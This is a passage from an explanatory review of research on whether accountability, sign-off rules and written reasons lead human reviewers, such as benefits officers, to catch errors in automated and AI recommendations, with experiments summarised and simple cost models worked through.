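The researchers had not specifically predicted the first result, and applying for a loan differs from selling a house in more than the pressure to justify a number. But the result is a warning that accountability could increase reliance on a machine if people think their audience regards machines as objective.

Conformity can also lead officers to override the system more often. If an auditor always asks why they did not question the system, they will probably make more overrides, whether or not those overrides are sound. Neither kind of conformity helps officers tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

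An agency could get closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by changing who reviews an officer's decisions. For example, an auditor from another office could decide each sampled claim from the file alone, before seeing what the system recommended or what the officer did. The officer could not prepare by guessing whether the auditor likes the system, so the best preparation would be to get the claim right.

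### Process accountability and outcome accountability

The agency also has to decide what the officer will answer for. Under process accountability, it judges how the officer reached the decision, for example whether they read the supporting documents. Under outcome accountability, it judges how the decision turned out, such as whether it survived an appeal.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. Patil and colleagues list experiments in which people judged on how they made decisions estimated probabilities better and were less inclined to keep spending money on something that was failing. But Patil and colleagues suspect that the experimenters also treated these process groups with more respect. Participants in those groups typically expected an interview about their reasoning, while many in the outcome groups just received a bonus for good results. The wording of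 a request may matter too, since "we ask that you explain" sounds friendlier than "you will be required to explain".

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found the opposite in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory by a certain date, and could update their estimates until the question closed. After everyone took a 90-minute training course, the researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally. Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and linked to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

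The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. A forecast that gives a 75% chance to an outcome that happens scores 0.125, while a 50–50 forecast scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the group judged on both scored 0.297 and the process group scored 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group also grew during the tournament.

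For individual forecasters, the difference between outcome and process accountability was much smaller, at 0.018, and did not appear on the early questions. Another group with no accountability did considerably worse, with an averaged score of 0.411. That comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random and gave them no feedback.

Feedback may also explain part of the outcome group's lead. Its members received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but did not see its accuracy scores until the end. Benefits officers rarely get such feedback, because they hear nothing about refusals that nobody contests.

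Process accountability had one clear advantage in the tournament. Written reasons from the process group persuaded readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group, and in both cases the changes usually improved the forecasts. A duty to explain might therefore help a supervisor who reads the explanation, even if it does little for the officer who writes it.

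Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested the effect on the writer more directly. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as leg length and the number of spots. They made 250 training judgements, ten for each of 25 bugs, and were told the correct answer after each one. One group had to justify 20 of these judgements, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. As in a random audit, participants did not know in advance which judgements they would have to justify.

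Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to make people rely more on explicit rules and less on memories of similar bugs. They predicted that this would reduce accuracy in the first experiment, where the features combined in a complicated way, and improve it for the 110 participants in the second, who could simply weight each feature and add up the results. But their statistical tests favoured no effect on accuracy. On new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points with justification and 5.5 without it in the first experiment, and 6.2 and 5.8 in the second. Participants also used much the same mental strategies whether or not they had to justify themselves.

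People became slightly less confident in their judgements immediately after being asked to justify them, so the request seems to have made them doubt their answers without improving them. The quality of their reasons was almost unrelated to their accuracy, so an auditor who graded their explanations would have learned very little about who was good at the task.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit in an office. Everyone in the experiments, including the comparison groups, saw the correct answers and earned money for accuracy, so they already had good reasons to try. Having to justify decisions might help more where people get neither feedback nor a reward for accuracy. But participants in the justification groups expected another person to use their explanations, while many officers can't expect that of what they write in a comment box.

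Employees can also game accountability for either outcomes or process. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Similarly, officers judged on how many of their refusals are overturned on appeal may write refusals that are harder to contest. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Officers judged on whether they opened the documents, for example, may open them without reading them.

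Experiments in real workplaces are rare. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) tested an accountability measure among 3,266 managers rating 17,149 employees at one company. It found no evidence that the measure narrowed the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees. The researchers do not think that a small sample or inattentive managers explain the result. Unfair treatment is a different problem from automation bias, so we can infer little from this result about whether an officer would find the employer's letter. But it shows that a company can introduce accountability on a large scale without changing the decisions it hoped to change.

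### A simple model of when checking is worth the effort

Reading a file takes time, and officers have other files to get through. The model below is this reference's own illustration of how accountability might affect that choice, and its numbers are invented. An officer checks a recommendation when the following product is greater than the effort of checking:

(chance of error) × (chance a check finds it) × (chance an error is traced back) × (penalty)

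Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and a check would find 60% of the errors. If an error gets through, there is a 20% chance that someone will trace it to the officer, who then suffers a penalty of 100. Checking a file takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale. A check lowers the officer's expected penalty by 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.6, which is less than the effort it takes, so nobody checks. If the agency raises the chance of tracing an error to 50%, the reduction rises to 1.5 and checking is worth the effort.

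The table shows what happens if the AI then improves. The last column assumes that checks never introduce new mistakes.

| AI error rate | Chance of tracing an error | Value of a check | Does the officer check? | Errors left per 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.6 | No | 5 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.5 | Yes | 2 |
| 3% | 50% | 0.9 | No | 3 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.3 | No | 1 |

When the system errs only 1% of the time, the officer stops checking, but claimants still do better than they did with the less accurate system and a careful officer. An improvement from 5% to 3% is just enough to make checking not worthwhile, so more errors reach claimants than before the upgrade. An agency that buys a better system may therefore need to strengthen accountability at the same time.

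A signature affects this calculation mainly by making errors easier to trace, but only if someone is looking for them. The pressure to check will probably be uneven, because wrong refusals are more likely to come to light than wrong payments. An officer responding to that pressure would check refusals more carefully.

The penalty also depends on what excuses the agency accepts. If "the system recommended it" reduces the penalty from 100 to 40, the value of a check in the 5% case falls from 1.5 back to 0.6. No penalty can help much when the officer can't get the evidence, because a check then has almost no chance of finding the error.

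Under process accountability, the agency in the model can penalise a skipped check whether or not the recommendation was wrong. Suppose it audits one file in fifty and imposes the same penalty of 100 on officers who have not read the documents. The expected penalty for skipping a check is then 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is enough to make officers check however accurate the AI becomes. This is a considerable advantage when errors are rare. But few agencies would punish an unread document as severely as a harmful refusal, and officers would stop checking if the penalty were below 50. The auditor must also be able to tell whether an officer read the documents or just clicked on each one.

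Many officers also check files because they care about the claimants. In the model, that concern acts as a penalty that applies even if nobody traces the error. The model is most useful for predicting marginal decisions, such as whether an officer checks a file closely on a busy afternoon with sixty left.

### What happened when wrong answers cost money

In the model, higher stakes lead to more checking, but the officer has to guess how often the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how much a bad guess can matter. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI advice was almost always wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI tended to answer with invented details.

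In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The last of these, with 853 people, is the closest to the officer's situation because the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. People without AI advice got 27% of the questions right with or without money at stake. People with the advice got 7% right without money at stake and 14% with it, so the money restored about a third of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

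In the other two experiments, people could choose whether to consult the AI. Having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one and from 11% to 16% in the other, while people without AI got between 27% and 33% right. Participants with money at stake also asked for advice less often, though they still asked on at least 4.5 of the six questions on average.

Putting money at stake made people only slightly more likely to admit that they did not know. In the experiment with automatic advice, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them, compared with 35% and 39% for people who had no advice. On those figures, participants with AI advice lost about 6.5 cents per question when money was at stake, while those without it lost less than one cent. The participants with advice had a financial reason to distrust the AI but apparently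 did not realise how unreliable it was.

The amounts of money were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation might have a bigger effect. Participants did not have to explain their answers, so the experiments tested a penalty without the other parts of accountability. The experiments also could not test how well people told good advice from bad, because the advice was nearly always wrong and anyone who became more suspicious of it did better.

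### When a reviewer overrides

After reading the letter, an officer still has to decide whether to go against the system. A rule about written reasons might affect that choice.

Suppose the officer faces a penalty of 10 for either wrongly following the system or wrongly overriding it. If the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is wrong, the expected penalty is 6 for following it and 4 for overriding it, so the officer overrides. With equal penalties, the officer overrides whenever they think the system is at least 50% likely to be wrong.

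Now suppose the agency requires a written reason only for overrides, as some workplaces do, and that writing one adds a burden of 4 for the officer. If *p* is the officer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, the expected burden is 10*p* for following it and 10(1 − *p*) + 4 for overriding it. Overriding has the lower expected burden only when *p* is above (10 + 4)/20, or 70%. An officer who is 60% sure that the refusal is wrong will now refuse the claim anyway.

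An officer may think the system is probably wrong but follow it because disagreeing is more trouble. Changing the form they have to fill in might help. Training them about automation bias would not, because they do not overtrust the system.

Unequal blame has the same effect as unequal paperwork. If an officer who wrongly follows the system receives a penalty of only 5 because they can point to the recommendation, they will override it only when they are at least 67% sure it is wrong, even if overriding requires no form.

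A higher threshold for rejecting recommendations can help if officers tend to reject good ones. But to reject fewer good recommendations and also accept fewer bad ones, officers need better information about the claim, which they get by checking the file.

If the agency requires a reason for both choices, and both reasons take the same effort to write, the threshold returns to 50%. But copying the system's reason is easier than composing an argument against it. If copying takes 1 unit of effort and composing takes 4, the threshold is still 65%. Asking every officer which document confirms the income figure would make the effort more equal, since answering takes about as much work whichever way they decide.

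## What happened when users of automated aids were told they would be held accountable?

Besides redesigning its forms, an agency can try to change how officers treat recommendations by telling them in advance that they will have to answer for their decisions. Psychologists began testing such warnings on users of automated aids in the 1990s. The warnings reduced errors in two experiments with students, but had no significant effect on airline pilots or on students who used an AI tool to choose job applicants.

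People tend to make less effort when they share a job with others, because each feels less responsible for the result. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer can become another member of the group, so its users pass some of their responsibility to it. Telling users that they will personally have to explain the result might prevent this.

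### Students and airline pilots in simulated flights

The most encouraging result comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who had students fly a simulator with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. Cummings reports that accountability also improved performance on the task as a whole.

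The overall improvement suggests that the accountable students kept using the aid but checked it more often. They could also have avoided commission errors by ignoring the aid, but their overall performance would probably have fallen. In the earlier NASA experiment, the aid improved people's responses to the events it handled properly, and students who ignored it would have lost that benefit.

Checking was also unusually easy. In the flight task that Skitka describes in the NASA report, the aid's messages appear on the same screen as the gauges and the map, so a participant can check a message with a glance. Even a mild expectation of being questioned could be enough to make people check when it takes so little effort, but a benefits officer who has to read a forty-page file may need a much stronger reason.

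In the flight-simulator experiment with airline pilots, by contrast, telling them they would be held accountable made no significant difference. However, the pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

Early reports emphasised this second finding. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments in which students and pilots who perceived themselves as accountable were more likely to verify the automation and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports its result for people who perceived themselves as accountable. Either summary could easily lead a reader to conclude that making people accountable had worked.

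An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose 20 of 40 pilots are careful by temperament. They always feel accountable and check 80% of the automation's actions, whatever the experimenters tell them. The other 20 never feel accountable and check 40%. The experimenters tell half of each type that they will have to justify their performance. Pilots who are told this check 60% on average, and so do those who aren't, so the instruction has no effect. But a researcher who sorts the same pilots by how accountable they felt will find that one group checks 80% and the other 40%.

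Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, and the instruction may have failed because it didn't change how accountable they felt. Commercial pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter's announcement may add little. This would still be a problem for sign-off, because an agency can't require officers to feel accountable when they sign. The finding might be more useful for recruitment, if the agency could identify people inclined to feel accountable.

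The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for any system that asks people to explain a decision afterwards. An officer who had only assumed that a claimant's payslips supported a refusal might sincerely tell an auditor that they did. The auditor would need to check the file to find out whether they did.

### Identifying targets with an unreliable aid

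Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested the effect of accountability on 52 undergraduates performing a simulated combat identification task, in which mistakes represent firing on one's own side or failing to spot an enemy. The automated aid was correct either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

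That result would be valuable to an agency with a poor system, but it has at least two possible explanations. The accountable participants may have become better at noticing when the aid was wrong, or they may have paid less attention to the aid altogether.

Suppose that people working alone would identify 75% of targets correctly. They would score 60% if they always followed the bad aid, 80% if they always followed the good one, and 75% if they ignored either. Ignoring the aids would therefore remove the difference in scores without anyone learning to tell good advice from bad, and people with the good aid would do five percentage points worse than if they had followed it. Counting how often accountable participants accepted correct and incorrect advice would help distinguish better judgment of the advice from less reliance on it.

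The study also had only 52 students, split across four combinations of reliability and accountability. With about 13 in each group, a few unusually good or bad performers could noticeably change a group's average.

### Sharing resources with an AI partner

*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied people working with an AI that was more like a colleague than an adviser. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 40 participants ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes, assigning doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients. A computer agent ran a second hospital, and each side could lend staff to the other. The agent lent more to people who lent more to it.

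Half of the participants read on a training slide that they would have to justify their strategies to a subject-matter expert in an interview afterwards. The other half heard that no data could be collected because a hard drive had failed. To make this believable, Wilkins left an unplugged drive beside the computer.

Accountable participants lent the agent 13.9 staff members on average, compared with 9.3 in the other group. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (58.0 against 53.2), while the participants' own hospitals treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The two hospitals together treated 137.6 patients in the accountable group and 135.8 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

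So expecting an interview changed how people behaved without clearly improving the result, and they did not report working harder. Perhaps they thought generosity would be easier to defend to an expert than keeping staff for themselves. People tend to move towards what they know their audience values, as they did in the earlier experiments on political opinions, and participants in a game about two hospitals might well have guessed that the expert valued cooperation.

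The experiment provides little evidence about automation bias, because the agent gave no recommendations that participants could wrongly accept. Wilkins also defines accountability as pressure that motivates people to attend to more information, so the definition already includes part of the hoped-for effect. The study is more useful for its comparison group, who believed that nobody could look at their results, while participants in most experiments assume that someone will.

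### Choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to current law. In it, 93 people in Austria, 90% of them full-time students, imagined that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants.

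A dashboard presented as an AI tool rated the applicants on its front page. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants could click on an applicant to open a profile, then more detailed pages on each of those three areas, and finally the transcript of an interview with a chatbot.

The researchers put three errors into the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could not discover these errors from the front page, so anyone who chose on the ratings alone could finish very quickly but would not know that anything was wrong.

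Kupfer and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group of 28 learned only how the dashboard worked. The responsibility group of 32 also read about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. They read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the selection, and would later answer questions about their reasoning. The warning group of 33 instead read how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

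The table shows each group's averages. The first three rows show how many pages participants opened, and "correct choices" is how many of the five best applicants they selected.

| Measure | Control | Responsibility | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detailed pages, second job | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Chatbot transcripts, second job | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
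| Correct choices, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

The responsibility group did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure, and it did not choose better applicants. The warning group opened significantly more of the detailed pages for the first job and more of the chatbot transcripts for the second, but it did not choose better applicants either.

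After the task, people in the responsibility group were more likely to agree that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale against 2.64 in the control group. Kupfer and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction had worked as intended. However, the control group had read nothing about the GDPR, so they had little reason to agree with the statement. Agreeing also meant claiming to have checked, and the responsibility group was readier to do so even though the software recorded no significant increase in checking. An agency that asked its officers to confirm that they had reviewed a file carefully might get similar assurances even if the officers were no more careful than before.

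The warning group looked at more pages than the control group but did not spend longer on them, so some of the extra checking may have been quick skimming. In the first job, the warning group spent an average of 231 seconds beyond the front page, compared with 310 in the control group. In the second job, the averages were almost the same, at 337 and 344 seconds.

However, the warning group rated its own decisions significantly higher than the control group did. Some of this difference is expected, since the rating scale included statements about having considered all the information. But if a warning makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, it could make them harder to correct later.

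### Was the recruitment experiment able to detect an effect?

Participants in all three groups chose at least 4.1 of the five best applicants on average, compared with the 2.5 expected from choosing at random. The control group could therefore have improved by at most 0.9 of an applicant for the first job and 0.54 for the second. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the task was probably too simple.

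Most people also did some checking without special instruction. The control group visited 7.4 applicants' profiles on average for the first job and 8.3 for the second. Participants could discover the errors once they went beyond the front page, so the more detailed pages may not have added much. Accountability would have more chance to make a difference in a harder task, with fifty applicants and an inbox filling up.

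Even so, participants who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better. Across all 93 participants, the correlation between detailed pages opened and correct choices was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. If opening more pages caused the better choices, the warning group's seven extra pages in the first job should have led to about 0.25 more correct choices per person. The actual difference from the control group was 0.29. But with only about 30 people in each group, a difference had to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. On the other hand, the warning group did slightly worse than the control group in the second job, so there may have been no real improvement.

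In the first job, the responsibility group opened 2.15 more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes no effect, a small harmful effect, and an effect as large as the warning's. Chance could also explain the difference between the responsibility and warning groups. So this study doesn't show that a warning works better than accountability, even though the warning produced significant results and the responsibility instruction did not.

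Kupfer and colleagues aimed to detect differences of 0.4 standard deviations and calculated that they needed 90 people. But a simple comparison of two groups needs about 100 people in each to detect a difference of that size reliably. With 30 people in each group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations.

The researchers measured checking by recording time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard for both jobs, which makes 18 measures. The responsibility group's average was higher than the control group's on 13 of them, and the warning group's was higher on 16. These measures overlap a good deal, so 13 out of 18 is weak evidence, about as consistent with a small positive effect of responsibility as with no effect.

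The researchers also excluded four people who worked unusually quickly in both tasks. This is common practice, because very fast participants may not be taking the experiment seriously. But these four may also have been the most inclined to accept the ratings without checking, and reviewers who do that are the ones a sign-off rule most needs to affect.

### Why do the results differ?

Accountability may not have worked on the pilots because, as professionals, they already felt accountable. That would not explain why it also failed to work in the recruitment experiment, where most participants were students.

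Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. They cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. This doesn't fit their own experiment very well, since they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, which is close to process accountability. In the successful flight experiment, by contrast, students were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. If anything, the comparison favours outcome accountability, as the ten-month forecasting tournament did. The comparison is rough, though, because Cummings says the flight participants had to justify both their strategies and their outcomes.

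It may be more useful to think of accountability as a way to direct effort towards a particular part of a task. In the flight task, following the moving target needed participants' most constant attention. Holding them accountable for accuracy made clear to them which part of the job mattered. A benefits officer also has competing goals, such as deciding correctly and finishing sixty files by the end of the day. If the agency holds officers accountable for "performance" but only ever asks about unfinished files, they may reasonably check less. Wilkins notes that experiments have compared accountable people with unaccountable ones but have not tested whether accountability can direct effort towards a chosen part of the task.

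The recruitment instructions also gave people different reasons to check. In the previous section's model, the value of a check depends partly on how likely the system is to be wrong and partly on what happens to a reviewer who misses an error. The warning raised people's estimate of how likely the dashboard was to be wrong. The responsibility instruction made missing an error more serious for the reviewer, but participants who thought the dashboard was nearly always right would still have seen little point in checking. No group received both instructions, so the study could not test the model's prediction that each would have a larger effect when combined with the other.

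Another possibility is that participants in the comparison groups already felt accountable. Kupfer and colleagues raise this explanation, noting that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found it difficult to manipulate responsibility in an experiment. People who come to a university laboratory expect researchers to evaluate them, and the usual instructions encourage them to take the task seriously. If so, telling some participants that they will be held accountable adds only a little to what they already feel, and most of the studies underestimate the effect of accountability.

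It can't be the whole explanation, however. Participants in the NASA experiment presumably expected the researchers to look at their results, and they had received feedback on their performance after each practice flight. They still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. So even if they felt watched in a general way, they made many errors that a more specific kind of accountability could have prevented.

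The hospital game avoided the problem by convincing the comparison group that nobody was collecting data. That makes the contrast larger, which may help explain why a clear change in behaviour appeared with only 40 participants. But it also makes the comparison less like an office, where officers know that the system logs their decisions and that they have a manager. The practical question is what a sign-off rule adds to the accountability they already have, and a comparison group that expects some evaluation may be more realistic for answering it.

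The strength of the instruction probably differed too. In the recruitment study, "answer questions about the reasoning" could have sounded like one more questionnaire, and participants did complete several questionnaires afterwards. Psychology students received course credit for taking part, and nobody's job depended on a good explanation, so participants may not have expected to be rewarded or punished for their answers. The interview with a subject-matter expert in the hospital game sounds more demanding, which might explain why it changed behaviour.

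Finally, chance could account for some of the disagreement. With groups as small as 13 or 30, several studies of the same modest effect would probably give a mix of significant and non-significant results. Readers may also see the positive results more often. When Wilkins reviewed the literature in 2019, he found only two published studies of accountability in human–automation interaction, the student flight experiment and the combat identification experiment, both of which had found a benefit. His review did not include the pilot experiment, which had found none.

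### How close are these experiments to workplace sign-off?

None of these studies tested formal sign-off in a workplace. Participants did not have to sign a recorded approval before a recommendation took effect, and their decisions did not affect real applicants or claimants. The experimenters tested only the effect of expecting to have to explain oneself. A signature might create that expectation, but it might also have other effects.

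Many employers could easily add a paragraph about legal responsibility to an AI tool's instructions, and the recruitment study comes closest to testing this. Its result gives them little reason to rely on such a paragraph alone. Kupfer and colleagues recommend telling reviewers what the system can really do and what errors it might make, and repeating this regularly because people relax when a system has worked well for a long time. They also suggest planting deliberate errors and pointing out any that reviewers miss, since experiencing a failure may affect people more than reading about one.

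Cummings expects accountability for people working with complex systems to come mainly from an organisation's structure and from policies set by senior managers. Such accountability could be much stronger than anything in the experiments, because an officer who might lose a promotion has more reason to check a file than a student who will receive course credit anyway. Regular audits could also teach officers which kinds of error the system makes, whereas the students had only a few minutes to find out.

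But workplace accountability can also be weaker, because employees learn whether anyone follows through. In the recruitment study, participants never had to justify their choices, but the researchers told the responsibility group this only at the end, so the group had to believe the announcement for just one session. If an agency never asked its officers about their decisions, they would soon stop expecting to be asked. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, or how often an organisation would have to renew them.

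The automated aids in these experiments were also much simpler than current AI systems. The flight aid displayed short messages, and the recruitment dashboard showed ratings that the researchers had prepared. A language model can give the officer a fluent explanation along with its recommendation. That might make checking easier if the explanation cites a document the officer can open. It also gives an officer who expects questions a plausible answer for the auditor, so the officer could feel well prepared without having looked at the file.

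## Does having to write down reasons reduce the acceptance of bad recommendations?

Officers who must write a reason before submitting a decision have to produce something for every file, whereas they can put off thinking about an audit that may never come. In a 2026 experiment, requiring a written reason made students accept far fewer bad AI suggestions without making them reject more good ones. The evidence from hospitals and courts is less direct, and most of it concerns rules that require a reason only when someone goes against the computer or the guideline.

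### An experiment with AI writing suggestions

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested the requirement in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to help settle a debate about teaching. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggest eight revisions to each draft, four sound and four flawed. Students saw all eight together, with a note that AI content can include mistakes, and chose which ones the AI should carry out.

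Each flawed suggestion had a different fault:

| Flaw | What the AI suggested | What a student needed to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Supporting the hypothesis with an invented or misapplied theory and fictitious references | Knowledge of the field, or a search for the references |
| Decontextualisation | Adding a data source that was irrelevant to the proposal | A clear idea of what the proposal was about |
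| Invalid inference | Interpreting possible results in a way that did not follow logically | Careful reading of the suggestion |
| Genre mismatch | Moving the main hypothesis behind a long background section | Some idea of how a short proposal should be organised |

One of the researchers read and checked 152 of the suggestions. All those meant to be flawed had the intended fault, but five of those meant to be sound also had a problem.

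The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to one group, who accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another 64 students also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| Measure | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
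| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, all other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws, so the average doesn't depend on one that was especially easy to spot.

A third group of 62 students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much as commercial writing tools allow. In this group, 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who had to click eight times. A technical error spoiled the later choices of those who picked "some", so the researchers used only this first answer. Splitting one approval into eight therefore seems to have made very little difference, although an agency might expect officers to think harder if they have to tick a box for each part of a recommendation.

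The share of students who accepted all eight suggestions was roughly half as large in the group that had to write reasons as in the click-only group, though chance could explain the difference. Having to write reasons also seems to have affected the other students. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 30% of flawed suggestions when they had to write reasons and 49% when they only had to click. This comparison is rough, because the requirement may have changed which students accepted all eight and were therefore left out.

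### Better judgement or general suspicion?

If writing reasons had only made students more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer sound suggestions as well as fewer flawed ones. To show that students got better at telling them apart, the researchers had to test for an interaction, meaning whether writing reasons affected acceptance of flawed and sound suggestions differently.

The test uses odds, meaning the chance of accepting a suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it. Writing reasons lowered the odds for flawed suggestions from 65/35 (1.86) to 41/59 (0.69), multiplying them by about 0.37. It raised the odds for sound suggestions from 81/19 to 86/14, multiplying them by about 1.44. Dividing the first multiplier by the second gives 0.26, whereas the result would be 1 if the requirement had made students equally wary of all suggestions.

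Tao and colleagues used a statistical model that also accounts for some students accepting suggestions more readily than others. They estimated the ratio at 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.36). The interval is far from 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement in discrimination.

The experiment provides less clear evidence on whether the requirement also reduces the acceptance of sound suggestions. Acceptance of these rose from 81% to 86%, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with a fall of about four percentage points. A fall of that size would matter little in this experiment, because half of the suggestions were flawed, but it could matter a great deal with an AI system that made fewer flawed suggestions.

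Suppose 5 in every 100 recommendations are wrong. If requiring written reasons reduces the acceptance of wrong recommendations by 24 percentage points, as it did for these students, it prevents people from accepting 1.2 wrong recommendations per 100. If it also reduces the acceptance of sound recommendations by four points, it causes people to reject 3.8 sound ones per 100. Whether the requirement is then worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the apparent improvement on sound recommendations is real, the requirement reduces both kinds of error.

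The researchers chose the high error rate to observe students' judgement in a single session, and warn against treating the acceptance rates as typical. A student who sees several bad suggestions in a few minutes also has good reason to stay alert. A benefits officer may write reasons for forty sound refusals in a row before reaching a wrong one, and by then writing them may have become routine.

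### What did the requirement change?

Both main groups decided on each suggestion separately, so the difference between them comes from having to write reasons. But students who did not accept everything took more than twice as long when they had to give reasons, and the extra time may have helped by itself. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that some suggestions should be rejected.

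Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone can't explain the result, because students went on accepting the sound suggestions. That rules out blanket suspicion fairly convincingly, but a hint that made students read everything more carefully could also have helped them tell good suggestions from bad. A cleaner test would have a comparison group write something of similar length that did not involve evaluating the suggestions.

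The timings suggest that slowing people down is not enough. Students who wrote reasons but still accepted everything took 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who only clicked, though the writers spent some of that time typing.

The experiment suggests that writing down reasons can help even when no one will check them. The survey software collected no names and the activity did not count towards a grade, so nobody could hold a student to a particular reason. Students in both groups knew that a class discussion would follow. The experiment therefore does not show an effect of accountability. An agency that also read the reasons might get a larger effect, or its officers might write what the agency wants to hear.

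In the experiments on imaginary bugs, by contrast, having to justify judgements did not make them more accurate. This may be because the people judging bugs had no advice to accept, so they had to work out every answer whether or not they justified it. Many of the students could finish without working anything out, and those who clicked "accept" on everything spent about seven seconds per suggestion. Asking for reasons can help more when people would otherwise skip the thinking.

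### What did the students write?

Tao and colleagues also analysed the 256 reasons that students gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. For every flaw, the most common reason for accepting was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students appealed to a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always nice, without asking whether this evidence was any good. Some repeated the AI's claim that a new structure would improve the flow.

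Many of the reasons students wrote for rejecting suggestions showed no more thought. A common one was that the change was "unnecessary", and some students pasted the same few words for every flawed suggestion. These students may have thought carefully and written little, so an auditor could not tell from the notes whether they had been careless.

Students diagnosed a flaw better when close reading of the suggestion was enough to find it. In 22 reasons about the invalid inference, they identified the logical mistake. For the fabricated theory, they raised the possibility that it was false in only 14 reasons. In 24, they objected that the theory contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and in 18 of those they gave no other objection. These students were right to reject the suggestion, but many of them would probably have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

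Some students rejected the theory because it included a counterargument. Rejecting it was correct in this case, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject good advice elsewhere, since strong proposals also include counterarguments.

The students who doubted the theory had tried to look it up, noticed that it clashed with what they knew, or said they would need to check before accepting it. Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons may mostly help people who already know the subject. They could not test this because the study's anonymous design left them without a measure of what each student knew beforehand.

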